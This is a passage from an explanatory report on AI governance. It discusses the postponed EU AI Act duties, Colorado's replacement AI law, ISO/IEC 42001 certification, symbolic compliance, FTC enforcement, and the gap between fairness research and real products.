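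There is a reasonable case for the delay, because without standards a small supplier would have to pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" means and might have to rebuild its product when the standard appeared. But applicants lose 16 months of protection because others finished the standards late, and companies that prepared on time gain little from having done so. The new dates are at least fixed, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* points out, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if some standards are late again.

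### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a similar law in May 2024, the first broad AI law in any US state. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess each system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in a special session in 2025 they only delayed the law until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

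On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, so the original law never took effect (Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026)). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, leaving neither version in force in December 2026. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but retains duties to inform people and keep records. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

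Colorado's replacement law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions such as hiring and lending. This phrase could cause the same trouble as New York's "substantially assist". The attorney general must issue rules explaining the phrase by the day the law takes effect (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*), so companies may have little time to learn whether they are covered. A lawsuit could add to the uncertainty. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the original law, the federal government joined the suit, and xAI had the option of extending its challenge to the replacement.

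According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law also replaces joint liability, under which either company could owe the full amount, with liability divided by fault. A developer is now liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to by contract. This is fairer to a developer whose customer misuses a product, but, as discussed earlier, somebody has to work out each company's share.

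### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many organisations also follow voluntary standards, which can apply in any country and don't need legislation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. To meet it, an organisation needs a policy, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside body can certify that these are in place. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups similar activities under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify organisations, so a company that claims to follow the framework has usually assessed itself.

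In the AI Index survey, 36% of organisations cited ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence and 33% cited the NIST framework, both of which were new answer options in 2025. The share citing the GDPR fell from 65% to 60%, and the share reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Certification requires much more than being influenced by a standard, so the 36% figure does not estimate how many firms are certified.

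A certificate is evidence that an organisation runs a process. Suppose a bank's policy is to measure the gap in default rates between ethnic groups, and the gap exceeds the bank's limit of two percentage points. If the right manager reviews the result, accepts the risk in writing and sets a date to review it again, the bank may have followed its process while still using the model. The certificate also covers only the part of the bank put forward for certification, which could leave out the debt-collection team. Because the bank pays the certifier, it can look for a lenient one.

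Certification still has some value. A certified bank should at least have a list of its AI systems and a named owner for each, which many of the organisations described earlier lacked. A company choosing a supplier can prefer one with a certificate, provided it also asks for test results on the product it is buying. But a certificate won't by itself satisfy the EU AI Act, whose presumption of conformity depends on the separate European standards.

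### The theory of symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known explanation of how companies can satisfy a law without achieving its purpose. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers recommended these to other firms until they became normal. Judges then increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In Edelman's account, employers had helped define what it meant to obey the law.

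The legal scholar Ari Waldman found much the same in privacy law. Companies responded to vague legal duties with policies, checklists, training and impact assessments, and bought software from vendors that promised compliance. Much of this work recorded decisions in ways that protected the company, while engineers kept designing products that collected a lot of data.

New York's experience partly fits the theory of symbolic compliance. The law was vague about whom it covered, companies interpreted it for themselves, and the city accepted nearly every audit it reviewed. But the employers Edelman studied enthusiastically adopted the outward forms of compliance, while most of New York's employers didn't post even one document. A likely reason is that an equal-opportunity office helped an employer in court, whereas a published bias audit can hurt it. Companies seem most likely to comply symbolically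 when doing so protects them, so ISO/IEC 42001 certificates probably deserve more suspicion of being symbolic than New York's audits do.

The EU has gone further than the American judges by writing deference into the law in advance, through the presumption of conformity. That deference may be harmless if the standards require companies to measure results and fix bad ones. If they mainly require documents, the theory predicts a lot of paperwork and little change. Nobody can test this prediction until companies have worked under the high-risk duties for some time.

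Colorado has dropped its annual assessments, which is part of what critics of paperwork might have wanted. But it also dropped the duty of reasonable care, which an attorney general could have used against a company with perfect records and a discriminatory product.

Edelman's theory leaves room for some offices and policies to work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) examined three decades of data from 708 US workplaces. Training to reduce managers' bias did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, but the numbers rose more broadly where employers had made specific people responsible for diversity. An appointment that begins as a gesture can evidently have an effect if the person appointed has a goal and some authority. Lawmakers worried about symbolic compliance might therefore do better to require organisations to name a person responsible for each system, with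 the power to stop it, than to require another report.

### What companies do when they expect a law

Defenders of regulation point out that it can change companies before it takes effect, and even if it is badly enforced. Deng and colleagues conclude that the expectation of rules can help firms build responsible-AI capacity, and they urge lawmakers to use this effect. As described earlier, legal risk is often a specialist's best argument for a budget. Staff hired with that budget can then also work on problems the law doesn't cover.

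The prospect of new laws may have led companies to hire more people for AI governance. Stanford HAI reports that AI governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025, when companies still expected the EU's duties for high-risk AI and Colorado's original law to apply in 2026. However, companies were also using far more AI that year and would probably have hired some of these people anyway.

If organisations fund compliance because they expect new rules, they may cut that funding when the rules are postponed. A finance director who refused to pay for compliance with Colorado's first law saved money, and will remember this when the next deadline approaches. Deng and colleagues also warn against rules that reward correct procedure over accountability. Staff hired to meet such rules may spend their time filling in forms.

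### Relying on the law that already exists

Some people doubt that AI needs many special laws. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces US laws against discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the Civil Rights Act already sets the right test for any hiring tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows relies especially on the Act's rules against disparate impact, which is at issue in the Workday case, but would still like Congress to pass new laws for risks that existing laws don't cover.

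This approach avoids several problems seen in New York. An employer can't avoid liability by arguing that its software only "assists" a recruiter, because the law covers the hiring practice however the employer carries it out. The law also forbids an unjustified result, whereas Local Law 144 only requires a report. In 2023 the Commission settled its first case of bias in hiring software, with a company whose system automatically rejected older applicants.

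But that case was unusually easy because the software had a fixed age limit. Rejected applicants seldom know when a subtler tool has put a whole group at a disadvantage, and the bias audits that could reveal it are required by the kind of special law this approach tries to avoid. The effect of existing law also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue on their own, as those in the Workday case are doing, but few can afford to.

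New York City now has a strategy that also stresses existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But those laws have gaps. WilmerHale explains that the city's consumer department can't challenge an "unconscionable" business practice until it completes a long rule-making process, and that a bill introduced in November 2026 would remove that obstacle.

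The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is using existing law in this way at the national level. It didn't need a new AI law because it can already act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena only demands evidence, so it doesn't show that either company did anything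 wrong.

The ban on deception can make a voluntary principle enforceable. If a company tells customers that it tests every product for bias and it doesn't, the FTC can treat the statement as a false claim, like one about a car's mileage. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. A company's lawyers may prefer "we care about fairness" to "we test every loan model for gaps between ethnic groups before release" because it is much harder to disprove, even though only the second statement gives engineers anything to test. Discrimination law doesn't encourage this vagueness, because it applies to lenders and employers whatever they have promised.

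## What researchers study and what practitioners need

A bank that promises to test its loan models for unfairness needs methods that work on real loan models, and it will look for them in published research. Researchers have written thousands of papers on the fairness, safety and reliability of AI, but they mostly study models before release, and fairness researchers often test their methods on a few old public datasets. Research on practitioners also has gaps.

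### What AI companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The team classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. It first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "fairness", "risk" and "testing", and kept about half the papers. It then used an OpenAI language model to reject about two-thirds of those and sort the rest into eight categories.

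Safety research made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on testing, evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Most of this work takes place before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-risk uses and problems. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any of them. The counts below give each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors:

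| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Disclosure and audits | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |
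| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 | |

If 18% of the 45 finance papers are about safety, these 11 institutions produced only about eight such papers in five years. The search may have missed some, because its only terms were "finance" and "financial", and a paper on loan approvals might use neither. None of the papers on users' behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

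Accuracy is an exception to the companies' low numbers, appearing in 1.6% of their papers and 0.8% of the universities'. A likely reason is that paying customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact, but are less likely to notice when it steers them towards a decision.

The sorting of papers into categories is less reliable than the keyword counts. The language model could assign each paper to only one category, although a paper on testing a released chatbot for bias fits at least three. Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models for this work in different parts of their paper, and they don't report how often the model agreed with human readers. They also belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which has an interest in finding that companies disclose too little.

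A count of publications also leaves out what companies study privately, including most of the results from monitoring their own products. The data end in March 2025, so the balance may have changed since. In that data, the team found a notable lack of company research on the safety of AI agents. Most of the large companies in EY's survey now test or use such agents.

### How far fairness research is from products

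In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), Nepomuceno and Petrillo looked at how close fairness research is to industrial use. They selected 95 studies from 1,722 search results and rated each one on the European Commission's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a technology proven in operation.

Of the 95 studies, 50 were rated at levels 3 to 5, where researchers show that an idea works in principle or in a laboratory. Another 26 were at levels 6 and 7, and 11 were at levels 8 and 9. The breakdown omits the remaining eight. University or research-centre staff wrote 82 of the 95 studies without a co-author from a company.

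The studies also concentrate on building and testing systems. The mapping links 46 of them to building and 38 to testing, but only seven to planning, seven to deployment and nine to maintenance. A second classification in the same paper puts 34 studies under monitoring and retraining, but most of these also appear under testing in the first classification, so the figure of 34 is not evidence that researchers often study products in use.

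Most research starts at an early stage, so early-stage work isn't a fault in itself. The selection rules may also have made the field look less practical than it is. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched one database for papers containing both "software" and "fairness", which misses much of the machine-learning literature. They also excluded papers that evaluated existing toolkits without contributing anything original, although a bank choosing a toolkit would find those papers useful.

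### Three datasets that stand in for the world

The 95 studies rely heavily on a few public datasets. Adult appears in 48, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) lists the known problems with these three, including contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes.

The Adult dataset comes from a 1994 US census survey, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. A bank has no use for that prediction because it can ask for a payslip. Ding and colleagues showed in 2021 that the measured unfairness and the effect of corrections for it depend on where researchers set the income threshold.

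The German Credit dataset sounds closer to the bank's needs, but it contains only 1,000 loans, made in the 1970s. Ulrike Grömping found in 2019 that the list explaining its codes was wrong. One code covers women who were married, divorced or separated as well as single men, so nobody can tell the sex of the people who have it. Researchers have nevertheless used the dataset to study bias between men and women.

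The COMPAS dataset records new arrests rather than new crimes, and some groups in it are tiny. In one recent analysis, the test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so the error rate for Native Americans could only be 0% or 100%.

Even if these datasets had no flaws, they would be a poor substitute for data from a live product. Each is a fixed table with a known outcome for every person, whereas the bank's data keep changing and have no outcomes for refused applicants. A method that does well on all three datasets may therefore still fail at the bank.

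Simson and colleagues built FairGround, a larger collection, to make such tests more varied. It contains 44 datasets of between 118 and 3.2 million records each, and software that prepares them consistently. Researchers can choose among 136 scenarios, each combining a dataset with one or more sensitive attributes.

The team tested seven methods for reducing bias, plus a model with no correction, on every scenario. It repeated this five times with different splits of the data, producing 5,440 models. No method was consistently the best, and many corrections changed the results by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. How well a method worked depended partly on how easily a model could predict the sensitive attribute from the other data.

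A bank can use FairGround to look for datasets that resemble its own and see which methods did well on them. But nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, and all are tables, so they can't show how a chatbot behaves. The datasets are also snapshots, so the bank would have to find out for itself whether a correction lasts.

### One correction, eight evaluations

Narla (2026), an independent researcher, tested a single fairness correction across several fields in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. The correction, a function in the Fairlearn toolkit, sets a separate cut-off for each group after training. Narla ran eight evaluations, two of which used the same law-school data. Each evaluation included two or three types of model, for 21 cases in total.

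The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. A positive prediction might be that someone will pass the bar exam or default on a loan. All the figures are for gradient boosting models.

| Data | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Law school | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Census income | Race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
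| Student maths results | Sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Health survey | Race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans | Income | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm loans | Type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Across all model types, the correction narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 cases where the gap had been more than 20 points, but widened it in three of the four cases where the gap had been less than five points. Narla concludes that a team should measure the gap before deciding whether to correct it.

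The failures in the high-gap cases were mostly measurement problems. Four of the five came from COMPAS and the census data, where very small groups determined the gap. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap in the census row falls from 30.2 to 7.8 points instead of rising. The fifth failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using records that were not used to train the model.

There is only weak evidence that the correction harms models that are already nearly fair. In one of the three cases, the gap grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two used the farm loans, where the groups are types of business rather than people. A gap of less than one point also has little room to shrink, so almost any large change to a model will widen it.

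The consumer loan results are a more useful warning. Before the correction, the model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction made the two rates almost equal, but it also raised the share of borrowers flagged from less than 4% overall to about 40% in every income group, twice the share who actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would turn away roughly ten times as many people as before.

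This increase had another cause besides the correction. Narla also told the software to choose cut-offs that gave equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and among people who repaid. That setting alone can lead a model to flag many more people, and the study has no comparison that separates the two effects. A bank that tries the same function should therefore check each group's approval rate as well as the gap between groups.

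### The blind spots of practitioner studies

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying people who run live systems, but most who do this rely on what practitioners tell them. Interviews dominate the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed practitioners as they worked and asked questions on the spot, and even fewer ran controlled experiments.

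Interviews are good for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common they are. These interview studies have 27 participants on average. If 10% of practitioners have a problem, a random sample of that size has a 94% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^27). But if nine of the 27 report a problem, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, even assuming a random sample, which real samples are not.

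People may also describe their work inaccurately without meaning to. A data scientist may say that the team tests for fairness when thinking of a single test last spring. In the study of code described earlier, Foalem and colleagues found no fairness metrics in the logging statements they sampled. Researchers would learn more by interviewing a team's members and then reading its test records.

The samples are also narrow. Most of the studies focus on Western countries, although Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share that include Americans, with 38% in one passage and the 80% cited earlier in another. Several papers report that Asian practitioners play down responsible AI in favour of technical progress, but the review covers too few studies from Asia to support a conclusion about the region as a whole. The research also concentrates on engineers, user researchers and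 responsible-AI specialists. Procurement staff and company lawyers appear much less often, although they help decide what a bank buys and what its contracts require.

The review calls for studies inside the companies that build the most advanced models, to fill the gap in research on generative AI. Peer review also delays publication, so a paper from 2024 may rest on interviews from 2023, when many companies had only just started using chatbots.

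Practitioners need evidence about which measures work, which more interviews and longer lists of barriers won't provide. Few of the studies propose tools tailored to a product or industry, and testing such tools properly takes longer than a single session. A large company could run the test itself, much as it already compares versions of a web page by showing each to a random half of its visitors. It could give a new fairness checklist to a random half of its product teams, then count the serious problems found before and after release.

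Research on engineering tools also has few long tests. Many of the mechanisms that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed are still prototypes. One phishing detector detects drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. These figures show that the software is fast, but a bank also needs to know whether its engineers would still act on the alerts a year later. Nirujan and colleagues don't report how many mechanisms have been tested for that long, and they recommend long-term studies of what the mechanisms cost to maintain.

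### Why the mismatch persists

Researchers often study public data because they can't get anything better. Narla planned to include hospital records but had not received permission to use them when the writing began, and used a public health survey instead. Generative AI companies hold the records of what users ask and how the products respond. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations while protecting privacy, covered people who used the company's own app but not businesses that connected to the model through their own software. A bank's chatbot would fall into the second group.

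Confidentiality limits what researchers can publish even when a company gives them access. De Souza Santos and colleagues had to withhold details of two of the four projects they studied, one for the energy industry and one that used language models in education. Readers can learn that the teams struggled to test for fairness but can't judge whether the same tests would suit their own product. Some companies also require academic partners to get approval before publishing, which could keep the least flattering results private.

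Academic careers probably reinforce the pattern. A researcher with a new algorithm can test it on the Adult dataset in an afternoon and compare it with dozens of earlier papers. Following one bank's loan model for two years might produce only one paper, and the bank could withdraw halfway through. In the mapping by Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 29 studies mainly propose a method or algorithm, while 12 mainly analyse how existing systems or practices perform.

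Companies have commercial reasons to publish little. Publishing records that show bias or manipulation could help someone sue them, and publishing a useful safety technique could help a competitor. Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest the drop may have been partly deliberate. The five companies in their study are unusually active in research. Ahmed and colleagues found in 2024 that most AI firms publish little or no research on responsible AI.

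Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief among AI researchers that the greatest danger comes from the model itself, because it might one day act on its own and cause a catastrophe. This part of their argument is weaker, because if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, companies need to know before they release it. Research before release can also find faults before they affect the public. Their objection is stronger when companies treat this research as a substitute for studying ordinary harms in products that millions of people already use.

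One proposal is to give outsiders different levels of access to records from high-risk products. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection for what they share, much as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. This would improve access, but chat records can contain medical and financial secrets. Adding noise to the records to protect individuals would also hide problems that affect small groups, so auditors would sometimes need the originals.

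### Research that did reach products

General research has often been useful to organisations that the researchers never worked with. Differential privacy began as theory, and the US Census Bureau later used it to protect privacy in the results of the 2020 census. Model cards began as a research proposal and are now a standard feature of model-sharing sites, and fairness and explanation toolkits have spread among practitioners.

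These examples weaken the complaint that research ignores what practitioners need. A method designed around one bank's software may be useless to a hospital, but Chouldechova's equation applies to both. Public datasets also let anyone repeat an experiment and find the mistakes, which outsiders can seldom do when the data is private to a company.

A method can reach products before anyone knows how well it works in them. Reweighing, which dates from about 2012, is the approach mentioned most often in the studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped. Amsterdam used a similar technique on its welfare model, and the correction worked in the city's tests but not when real people applied. Years of experiments on fixed datasets could not have shown whether the correction would last.
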